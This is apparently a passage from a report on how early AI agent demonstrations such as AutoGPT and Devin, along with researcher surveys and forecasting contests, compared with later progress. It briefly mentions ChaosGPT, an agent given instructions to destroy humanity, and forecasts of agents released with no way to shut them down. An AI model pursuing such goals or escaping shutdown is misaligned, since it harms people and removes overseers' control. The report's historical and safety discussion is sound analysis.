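Part of the problem may have been that GPT-4 had mostly learned to imitate text, and finished text contains few examples of someone recovering from the particular mistakes a language model makes. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell had shown in 2010 that an imitator's total errors can grow with the square of the number of steps, because one mistake leads to situations its examples never covered, where it makes mistakes more often. Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts, including the bad ones, and Understanding AI credits it with making reliable agents possible.

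### 100,000 stars in three weeks

AutoGPT spread through GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can bookmark projects with a "star". Know Your Meme put it at 33,000 stars on 12 April. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* reported that it passed 100,000 on 21 April, putting it ahead of Node.js and Kubernetes, which much of the internet runs on. VentureBeat quoted a description of it as the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. Starring a project is free, so these figures measure attention and are weak evidence of what anyone expected.

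Some publications did say what they expected. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, written for AI developers, announced that "the fifth killer app is here, and it is Autonomous Agents". It counted writing tools, image generators, coding assistants and chatbots as the first four. Fast Company Middle East thought the programs looked like an important step towards artificial general intelligence. Motherboard wrote that AutoGPT made a language model into an agent capable of "learning from its mistakes", but users found almost the opposite. GPT-4's weights never changed, and the notes in AutoGPT's memory often failed to stop it repeating itself.

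The investors were more careful than the press. Sequoia Capital said it was unclear how useful the programs were for real tasks. In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, also published by Sequoia, Chen judged that agents were better at planning than at acting reliably, and called the demonstrations "cherry-picked". In *Auto-GPT*, the project's own description, Significant Gravitas presented the program as an experiment but said it would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set".

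In April, Learning Ecosystems published a collection of excited tweets, including one in which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called AutoGPTs the "next frontier of prompt engineering". At a Microsoft conference in May, however, he said that AutoGPT did not work very well and that he would not advise anyone to use it in practice, though it was worth taking inspiration from. He recommended assistants that work under human oversight, and compared newer methods that explore several lines of reasoning to AlphaGo's tree search.

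### Alarm and reassurance

Writers on AI safety had long worried about systems that pursue goals, and thousands of people were now building them for fun. Somebody soon made ChaosGPT, a copy of AutoGPT with instructions to destroy humanity, but it only ran some web searches and posted a few tweets.

In April the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On AutoGPT* that the program had accomplished "Nothing, absolutely nothing", but he took the idea seriously and welcomed the experiments. He argued that people were clearly going to turn language models into agents sooner or later, so it was safer to start while the models were weak. Otherwise there would be an "agent overhang", in which powerful agents would appear suddenly once someone added a loop to a very capable model. A commenter on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* went further and suggested that crude agents might cause a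 disaster small enough to contain but alarming enough to make governments act.

In Zvi's summary, Sarah Constantin, another writer, held that a dangerous agent would need a causal model of the world and goals that stay the same when its way of describing the world changes. She thought neither would arrive in the 2020s, and probably not in the 2030s, partly because there was little money in solving these problems. Zvi thought she was badly wrong about the money, and the next two years proved him right. Her forecast about dangerous agents is harder to settle, because people still disagree about whether current systems have the properties she listed.

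Others doubted the demonstrations. One LessWrong post from that month was titled *“GPT agents” are cool experiments, but the demos look sort of fake?* By the end of 2023, most people had stopped using AutoGPT and BabyAGI.

### Three tests of the 2023 agents

Researchers published three demanding tests between July and November 2023. GAIA has 466 questions that are simple but tedious for a person, such as finding a fact on one website and combining it with a number from another. The last column averages the levels by their number of questions:

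| Success rate | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 4.2% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 14.6% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 92% |

AutoGPT's loop therefore added about half a percentage point to GPT-4's overall score, and on the middle level it lowered the score. AutoGPT took 7.6 minutes on average to answer a Level 1 question, compared with 6.8 minutes for a person and 11 seconds for GPT-4 alone. One of the paper's authors worked at AutoGPT, so hostile testing cannot explain the result. Plugins, which gave GPT-4 tools such as a browser and a calculator, helped much more, but the researchers had picked them by hand for each question. Mialon and colleagues took this as a sign of tools' potential and thought the remaining gap left room for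 progress over the "coming months and perhaps years".

WebArena tests agents on working copies of websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a site for software projects. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) reported that their best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of 812 tasks, while computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample. When an earlier prompt told GPT-4 to stop if a task was impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. Deleting that instruction raised its overall score by almost three percentage points. GPT-4 was also inconsistent on tasks that were variations on a template, solving every variation for only four of 61 templates.

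*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 real problems from popular software projects, along with the tests that each fix had to pass. The projects averaged 438,000 lines of code. Claude 2, the best model, solved 1.96% of the problems. There is no human score for comparison, although people had already fixed every problem. In these first results, a search program chose some files and the model had to write its fix in one attempt without running anything, so it was not working as an agent. In almost half the cases, the files it received included none of the ones that needed changing, so a loop could clearly help by letting the model look for other files.

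### Trying again is cheaper

By 2024 dozens of research groups were publishing agents that were more elaborate than AutoGPT and that planned, reflected on their errors and debugged their own code. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, compared three of these agents with much simpler methods on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that come with example tests. One simple method, "warming", asked the model again up to five times when its code failed a test, raising the temperature a little each time so that the answers would vary.

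Warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Two of the agents cost over 50% more to run, and the third cost more than 50 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that nobody had shown that reflection or planning caused the gains. This was fair for short problems, and they acknowledged that both might still help on harder ones like those in SWE-bench. Pollack and Blair had similarly questioned whether TD-Gammon's learning rule explained its success, but Kapoor and colleagues compared the methods directly.

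They also looked at STeP, the top agent on WebArena, whose 35.8% was more than double the original score. Its developers had written in procedures for the kinds of task in the test. To find a forum user's profile, for instance, it added "/user/" and the name to the web address, which would fail if the site changed its address format. Of the 17 agent tests they examined, only five had or planned a suitable set of held-back tasks to catch such shortcuts. They also noted that tests can make agents look worse than they are, since real users correct them. In one earlier experiment, simple human feedback raised GPT-4's score on hard programming problems from 0% to 86%.

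### Devin's side job

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin as the "first AI software engineer". Devin had a code editor, a command line and a browser. It solved 13.86% of a sample of 570 SWE-bench problems, about seven times Claude 2's rate. One launch video presented it as earning money on Upwork, a freelancing website.

The following month Carl Brown, a veteran programmer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs, went through that video in detail. The client had asked for instructions for running an image-recognition model on a cloud server, and Devin had done something else. Some of the errors the video showed it fixing were in code it had just written. Brown did the job in a little over half an hour, while the times on Devin's screen suggested that Devin had taken many hours. The actions in the video were real, but they did not support the claim that Devin could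 do paid freelance work.

The SWE-bench score held up better. Within weeks, a Princeton group released SWE-agent, which anyone could inspect, and it solved 12.5% of the benchmark's tasks with GPT-4 Turbo.

In January 2025 three researchers at Answer.AI, a small research company, described a month of using the finished version of Devin. It succeeded at three of 20 tasks, failed at 14 and gave unclear results on three. The researchers could not predict which tasks it would complete. On one, it spent more than a day attempting something that the hosting service did not support. The sample was small and the testers chose the tasks, but the results were far from what the launch had suggested ten months earlier.

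### Better models or better scaffolds?

Scores on all three tests rose a great deal over the next two years:

| Test | Best in the original 2023 paper | Later score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 14.6% | 64.8% (October 2025) | 92% |
| WebArena | 14.4% | 58.1% (OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, January 2025) | 78.2% |
| SWE-bench | 2.0% | 80.9% on an easier subset (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) | Not measured |

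The GAIA figure comes from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran nine models on nine tests and tracked the cost. Some developers had already reported similar scores. *AutoAgent* (2025) lists one agent that scored 63.6% early that year on the questions with public answers. It also notes that GAIA's strict marking rejects some correct answers, such as "840 citations" when the answer key may contain only the number.

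The SWE-bench comparison overstates the later models' improvement. The subset, SWE-bench Verified, leaves out problems that human reviewers found unclear or unfair, and when OpenAI introduced it in 2024, GPT-4o scored about twice as high on it as on the full set. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after finding faulty tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training. Even so, no plausible correction would bring 80.9% down to near 2%.

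GAIA scores give a rough estimate of how much of the improvement came from scaffolds and how much from models. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists agents that all ran on GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 4%, AutoGPT 5% and FRIDAY 24%. Better scaffolding therefore added about 20 points with the model roughly fixed, though OpenAI updated GPT-4 during that time. The other 41 points, from 24% to 65%, came with newer models and newer scaffolds together. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tested GPT-4.1 in two scaffolds and it scored about 50% in both, so by then the choice between two competent scaffolds made little difference to that model. By this estimate, about a third of the improvement came from scaffolds and most of the rest from models.

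However, the split depends on the scale. Measured in odds, the rise from 4% to 24% is nearly eightfold, and the rise from 24% to 65% is less than sixfold. Someone who thinks the first successes are the hardest could reasonably give scaffolds half the credit.

SWE-bench results show more clearly when the scaffold mattered and when the model did. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% of the problems when it had to answer in one attempt and 12.5% inside SWE-agent, where it could search the code and run tests. Later gains came mostly from better models. The SWE-bench team later wrote mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines whose only tool is the command line. On the Verified subset, GPT-4o scored about 22% in it and Claude Opus 4.5 about 74%. Anthropic's own, more elaborate set-up raised Opus 4.5 to 80.9%, a gain of around 7 points, compared with 52 from the change of model.

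Models have improved partly by learning to do what scaffolding used to do. Developers now train models in loops of this kind, with rewards for finishing the task, so the models have learned to plan, check results and try again without a scaffold prompting each step. Models can now complete many tasks in a loop as simple as BabyAGI's, which they could not do in 2023.

### April's enthusiasts and December's sceptics

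In April 2023, agents were not yet the killer app that enthusiasts thought they were. Anyone could have found this out by running AutoGPT for an afternoon, and many people did. The enthusiasts were right that language models run in a loop would become an important product, but most of them gave no date. Coding agents that many programmers used every day arrived about two years later, in 2025.

By the end of 2023 it was reasonable to say that AutoGPT did not work, but some people made the larger error of concluding that language models could not be agents at all. GAIA had just shown that good tools could more than triple GPT-4's score, and SWE-bench had an obvious handicap that a loop could remove. GPT-3's history also gave some reason to think that the next models would make fewer mistakes per step. Sceptics tended to use the formula for compounding errors as an argument against agents, but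 the same formula implies that cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% per step lets an agent take about five times as many steps with the same chance of success.

The evidence did not make rapid success certain, though. On WebArena, GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by only three points with the same prompt, and few people outside the laboratories knew how much reinforcement learning would help. A sceptic who expected useful agents to take five years was too pessimistic by about three years, and an enthusiast who expected them within months was too optimistic by roughly as much. It is also hard to say how many people held the strong sceptical view, because most of those who lost interest stopped using the programs and wrote nothing.

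The best forecasts, including Karpathy's and Zvi's, judged AutoGPT separately from the idea behind it. Zvi expected AutoGPT to stay severely limited and to deserve being called "overhyped". He also expected the first useful agents to handle narrow tasks with people checking them, and the next generation of models to make agents much more robust. All of that happened. His more detailed predictions were less successful. He thought that by the end of 2023 people would have set agents loose on the internet with no way to shut them down, and that games full of language-model characters would be popular within the year. No well-known example of either appeared in time.

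### A sound idea with a weak model

AutoGPT's own result was the weakest of the six demonstrations. It did run without supervision, but it accomplished very little and scored hardly better on GAIA than the model it ran on. The examples that circulated in April 2023 were selected successes, and Devin's Upwork video had a similar fault.

Language-model loops improved with added resources more than almost any other approach in this report, but the most important resource was a better model, which AutoGPT's developers could not supply. Running the 2023 version for longer mainly added steps and raised the bill. In April 2023, researchers had no scaling evidence for agents comparable to GPT-3's results across eight model sizes, so confident predictions of rapid improvement rested on analogy.

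The loop transferred very well, and agents now use the same cycle of tool call, result and next step in software engineering, web browsing and research, including in the large agent teams of 2026. Skill transferred less evenly. The procedures written into STeP would have failed on an unfamiliar website, and Devin's testers found that success on one task was little help in predicting success on the next.

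Useful agents took about two years to arrive, much longer than the excitement in April implied but much less time than the disappointment in December implied.

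## What dated forecasts and expert surveys show

People tend to quote old remarks about AI that turned out to be strikingly right or wrong, so a collection of quotations can support almost any story. Surveys and forecasting contests are harder to cherry-pick because they record every participant's answer, with a date, before anyone knows the outcome. They can also show whether a demonstration changed the minds of a whole field or only a few enthusiasts.

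### Three surveys of machine-learning researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, first surveyed authors from leading machine-learning conferences in May and June 2016, about two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported two later rounds. The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Some participants instead estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt.

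| Survey | Responses | Response rate | 50% chance of machines beating people at every task | 50% chance of machines being able to do every job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Each participant gave three dates or three probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. If one participant gives an event a 90% chance of happening by 2047 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, so a 50% date does not mean that most participants expect the event around then.

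AlphaZero and GPT-3 appeared between the first two surveys, yet the predicted date for machines beating people at every task moved by only one year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reported a similar date, 2060, from a late 2019 survey that used a slightly easier definition. The date then moved 13 years between mid-2022 and October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The field as a whole therefore seems to have reacted little to GPT-3 and strongly to its successors. The 2023 survey had different respondents, drawn from more conferences, but those from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the rest.

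An older survey gave earlier dates, but for a much less demanding milestone. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. Their paper, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, reports a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of this.

### Poker on time and mathematics decades early

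Grace's surveys also asked when a leading laboratory would be able to build systems for 32 narrower tasks. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the 2016 and 2022 answers with what had happened by 2023. The forecasts below are the median years in which researchers saw an even chance of success, and the outcomes include later events:

| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Outcome |
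|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023, disputed |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021, disputed |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2020 | 2025 | Disputed |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 2027 | Arguably 2020 |
| Beat the best at Go after playing no more games than they have | 2024–25 | 2032 | Not by 2023 |
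| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |

The 2016 forecasts looked excellent in 2023, when Alexander counted six tasks that AI had achieved earlier than forecast and six that were late. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, judged that AI had achieved ten of the 32 tasks and gave the surveyed researchers a Brier score of 0.21. Making every predicted time 1.5 times longer worsened the score to 0.26, and making them all 1.5 times shorter worsened it to 0.29. Shuffling the dates among the tasks gave 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first. But 0.21 is not an impressive score, because someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that came true, would have scored about the same.

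The 2022 forecasts did much worse. By Alexander's count, nine tasks came earlier than forecast and none came later, and researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had already been done before the survey. For example, a program called Pluribus beat top poker professionals in 2019, but the median forecast in 2022 was that this would happen in 2027. Alexander credits ChatGPT with five more, about three months after the survey closed. Researchers had expected those five to take four to ten years.

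Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable rather than a date. If "about six years" sounds right for a moderately hard problem, people will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. The median forecast did slip by three years over those six years, about halfway between keeping the same date and staying the same number of years away. If he is right, the 2016 group's accuracy was partly luck.

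Whether AI counts as having done a task often depends on who is judging. Rethink Priorities first counted StarCraft as achieved because DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten professionals, then changed its verdict because it took "the best" to mean the very best player. It also marked the history essay as unachieved, partly because a teacher had given two of ChatGPT's essays 9 out of 20 or less. For the sorting programs, reviewers disagreed over whether a model that had seen similar code in training was working only from the description it received. Both Alexander and Rethink Priorities marked Atari as unachieved. Agent57's results in 2020 arguably met the survey's standard of beating professional game testers, but a strict judge could object that they covered only 57 of the hundreds of Atari games.

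The forecasts for mathematics were wrong regardless of such disputes. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, well above the best human entrant and 26 years earlier than researchers had forecast in 2016. The 2023 survey added a question about solving a long-standing open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that researchers expected this to take 27 years. AI agents solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than three years after the survey.

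### Steinhardt's contest and the persuasion tournament

Forecasting benchmark scores avoids most arguments about whether AI has passed a milestone. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, announced the results of a contest in which forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prizes by predicting these scores. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 13% by June 2022, 21% by 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high.

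Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, scored 50.3% in June 2022. The forecasters had therefore been about three years too slow, even though they were predicting less than a year ahead. They also expected a top score of 57% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but the best score was about 67.5%. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of whether image-recognition systems can withstand deliberately altered pictures. The contest therefore showed fast progress in language models, but not in machine learning generally.

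The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament began in June 2022 and ran until October, so its participants had months to take Minerva into account. They still expected too little. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the average probabilities that they had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
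| Best MATH score by 2024 | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best MMLU score by 2024 | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, by 2024 | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, though not over the tournament as a whole. General caution about technology cannot explain the errors, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* found that both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. A more likely explanation is that superforecasters rely on how often things have changed in the past, which works well in politics but badly when progress suddenly speeds up.

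### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, some forecasters had adjusted. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
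| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those of Steinhardt's contestants, partly because OpenAI announced a stronger model, o3, around the time the survey opened. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and the organisers later added its results to the survey. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. An out-of-date starting figure explains some of the gap, but even tripling the correct figure, $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion.

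These forecasters were far from typical. Most joined through a newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Participants who gave later dates predicted benchmark results at least as accurately, so the group's good record on benchmarks does not show that they are right about 2030. Someone can expect high test scores and still think that the tests leave out most of what makes a worker useful.

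The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, regularly surveys a broader group of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Many of the same people answer each time, so researchers can see when individuals change their minds. Sarma and colleagues consider this the panel's main advantage over one-off surveys.

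The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth round, in April and May 2026. The round repeated a mid-2025 question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

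The same round gives 2050 as the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence, defined as outperforming 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. That date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, which the experts gave an 80% chance. An overall chance of 50% therefore requires a conditional chance of 62.5% (50/80). The conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so the overall 50% date is about 2057.

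Short-term forecasts from the panel still tend to be too low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. The figure was 1.5 hours when the eighth round opened, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Within three weeks, METR had measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier round, in which the median forecast for the best 2026 score on a set of hard programming problems was 14%. A model had already scored 33%.

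### Researchers who moved their own dates

Surveys rarely explain why anyone changed their mind, but a few researchers have published revisions with reasons. Alex Irpan, who wrote in 2018 that deep reinforcement learning did not work yet, has done so twice. His target is AI that can match people at 95% or more of economically valuable work:

| Date of forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
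|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 |
| 2020 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2045 | 2070 |

In 2020, shortly after GPT-3 came out, Irpan decided that he had given too little weight to computing power and scale. He revised his forecast again in 2024 because of progress in language models. Across both revisions, his 10% date moved 17 years earlier, his 50% date moved only five years earlier, and his 90% date stayed the same. He was taking a fast outcome much more seriously but had not concluded that it was likely. Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report forecasting AI from trends in computing power, moved her central estimate further, from about 2050 in 2020 to about 2040 in 2022.

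In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that this had probably been true at the time but that models were now close. He had doubted that models could produce new insights, but their solutions to open mathematical problems changed his mind. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, which gives him both inside knowledge and a reason for optimism.

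These cases cannot show in which direction researchers usually err, because people who change their forecasts are more likely to publish an explanation than people who don't. Shane Legg, for example, kept his forecast of 2028 for more than a decade, so he had no revision to explain.

### Benchmarks, adoption and distant milestones

Forecasters have mostly underestimated benchmark scores. Their forecasts were too low in 2021 and 2022, close in 2025, and too low again on at least two measures for 2026. SWE-bench Verified is the main exception.

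Forecasters underestimated AI revenue and overestimated public concern. Well-known people have often expected AI to change the workplace too soon. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, counts one success and four failures among the predictions it has settled. The success was a prediction of a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about AI replacing radiologists and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site selects the most prominent claims, which are likely to be the boldest. Its verdict on Altman is also debatable because many programmers were using coding agents every day by 2025.

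The accuracy of forecasts depended as much on the type of task as on how distant it seemed. Rethink Priorities found that between 2016 and 2023 AI progressed faster than forecast in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Researchers noticed this too, and between 2016 and 2022 they moved their dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants later, and their date for automating AI researchers earlier. Of the narrow tasks, mathematics seemed the most distant to researchers, and they misjudged it the most, probably because they ranked tasks by how hard they are for people. The most distant forecasts, such as when machines will beat people at every task, can't be checked yet.

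### How much the answers depend on the question

Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents asked when machines would have a 50% chance of beating humans at every task put that year 17 years away. Those asked for the probability by certain years gave answers that implied 34 years. Forecasts for "every occupation" were about 70 years later than those for "every task", although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Many respondents had probably never thought much about these questions and produced a number on the spot.

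Survey results also depend on who answers. In 2016, researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected machines to beat people at every task in 30 years, while those whose first degree was from North America expected it to take 74. Roughly four out of five people ignored each survey invitation, and in 2016 the people who didn't reply had more citations on average than those who did. Grace and colleagues found no sign that this distorted the results much, but they could only check characteristics they had measured.

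There are fewer independent tests here than there seem to be. ChatGPT accounts for five of the nine early successes that Alexander counted against the 2022 forecasts. Results on MATH, MMLU, the olympiad and the Putnam competition all depended on the rapid improvement of language models. A forecaster who failed to foresee that improvement would have been wrong on all four, while one who foresaw it, or just guessed high, would have looked like an expert in several fields.

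## Which features of the demonstrations predicted later progress

Anyone looking at a new demonstration would like to know which features of the old ones pointed to what came next. For the six systems, the four questions have these answers:

| System | Was the result real? | Did it improve with resources? | Did it transfer? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | Yes, though expert play needed hand-made inputs | Yes, over a narrow range | Not to chess or Go in the 1990s; later, with large changes | 21 years to video games, 25 to chess and Go |
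| MC-AIXI | Yes, with well-chosen inputs | Yes, but only on small inputs | To nine small tasks, and no further | Atari fell almost three years later, to another method |
| DQN | Yes, with slightly flattering scores | The original levelled off; its successors did not | The method did, the trained networks hardly | About six years to the hardest Atari games |
| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes, in training and in play | To other games, then to mathematics and code | Seven years to language models |
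| GPT-3 | Yes | Yes, close to a published formula | Yes, to many short tasks | Under three years to GPT-4 |
| AutoGPT | It ran, but accomplished little | With better models, not longer runs | The loop did, the skill unevenly | About two years to useful coding agents |

A demonstration is counted here as leading to progress if later systems kept its main idea and could do far more than the original. Five of the six meet that standard, and MC-AIXI does not. With so many successes, the six are a poor test by themselves, because any feature that most of them share will seem to predict success, even if it is irrelevant. A better test adds demonstrations whose makers also spoke of general intelligence but that led to less. Three well-known ones are OpenAI's Universe, the vision and game programs of the start-up Vicarious, and DeepMind's Gato.

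### Universe, 2016

Universe was a platform for training agents, which OpenAI announced in *Universe* (2016) with a thousand environments, including Flash games and simple browser tasks. It ran ordinary programs on a remote desktop, where an agent saw the screen's pixels and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience of some programs to master unfamiliar ones quickly, and wrote that this would be "a major step towards general intelligence".

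The company hoped to repeat the progress made on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures on which error rates had fallen from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016. Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, suggested in *Issue 19* of his newsletter (Clark, 2016) that competition in the field was shifting from fixed datasets to environments and computation.

The first results from OpenAI's Universe were modest. An agent learned a speeded-up version of Pong in an hour and scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people scored −11. Agents also learned several racing games. On some browser tasks, reinforcement learning had trouble finding any reward, so OpenAI had the agents imitate recorded human demonstrations instead. OpenAI acknowledged that solving all of Universe was far beyond current techniques. MIT Technology Review ran the headline *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer*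 (2016). Nine days after the launch, the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo described the obstacle to Scientific American (2016), saying that a network that had learned to find its way around one maze was "completely lost" if someone changed the maze's colour.

OpenAI had promised a test of transfer between tasks within weeks, but it seems never to have released one for Universe. A notice on the public code for *Universe* now directs users to OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018), which contained over 1,000 emulated console games and no web browser. Gym Retro also had a narrower purpose: studying whether an agent could generalise between games with similar concepts but different appearances.

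### Vicarious, 2013 to 2017

Vicarious announced in 2013 that its software could solve 90% of CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters websites use to keep out automated programs. Co-founder Dileep George said that an algorithm that could solve vision in general would be a general AI, and that CAPTCHAs were a step toward it. His co-founder Scott Phoenix did not expect to demonstrate full AI before 2028.

The company showed a video and published no paper. In Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*, George said that writing papers encourages researchers to think only a year ahead. Yann LeCun replied that other groups also had impressive results, and had published them on benchmarks that allow comparison. Luis von Ahn, who co-invented the CAPTCHA, had already received as many as 50 claims to have beaten it.

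*A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, published four years later, describes a program with much built-in structure. For example, it assumes that an image contains objects in front of a background, and that an object's outline is separate from its surface. On one test of reading text in photographs, the program beat deep neural networks while using 300 times less training data. According to Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017), a single model solved between 57% and 67% of CAPTCHAs, depending on the supplier, and a model tuned to one style solved up to 90%. A CAPTCHA counts as broken if a program can solve 1%, so the claim to have broken CAPTCHAs was correct. But the headline figure from 2013 matched the model tuned to one style, while the argument about general AI depended on the more general model.

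Vicarious also built the program that beat A3C at altered versions of Breakout, though that program was given a list of the objects on the screen. Little later work built on either program, and mainstream vision research stayed with deep networks. Vicarious turned to industrial robots. IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company* reports that Vicarious had raised $250 million by the time Intrinsic bought it, and that George and a small team joined DeepMind.

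### Gato, 2022

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gato, a single neural network that plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. Its training data covered 604 tasks. The researchers converted all of the data, including joystick presses and robot joint movements, into tokens and trained Gato to predict the next token, much as OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on text. For games and robots, most of the data came from specialist agents that had each learned one task. Gato reached at least half of the specialist's score on more than 450 of the tasks.

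On 14 May 2022 Nando de Freitas, one of the paper's senior authors, wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He was replying to an opinion article that claimed humans would never achieve general AI. The rest of his post, reproduced in The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*, also calls for better memory, more kinds of input and innovative data, so he meant more than making Gato bigger. The Independent's *‘The Game is Over’* reported that he thought Gato only needed scaling up to rival human intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind*, Gary Marcus replied that if his children routinely made errors like Gato's, he would take them straight to a neurologist.

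The paper gave the slogan little support. Reed and colleagues trained networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights. The larger ones did better, but they tested these on tasks from the training data. They also held back four tasks to see whether training on the others would help Gato learn them. It helped with some, but not with the Atari game Boxing. *Gato's generalisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggested that Gato might be a new way of compressing many specialists into one network rather than a step towards generalisation. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) also found that Gato did not yet benefit fully from sharing one network between tasks.

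### Steady improvement with resources

GPT-3 and AlphaZero are the best evidence that improvement with scale predicted later progress. GPT-3's loss followed a trend that researchers had already published, and AlphaZero became stronger with both more training and more search. TD-Gammon also improved with more hidden units, and researchers eventually achieved much more with its approach.

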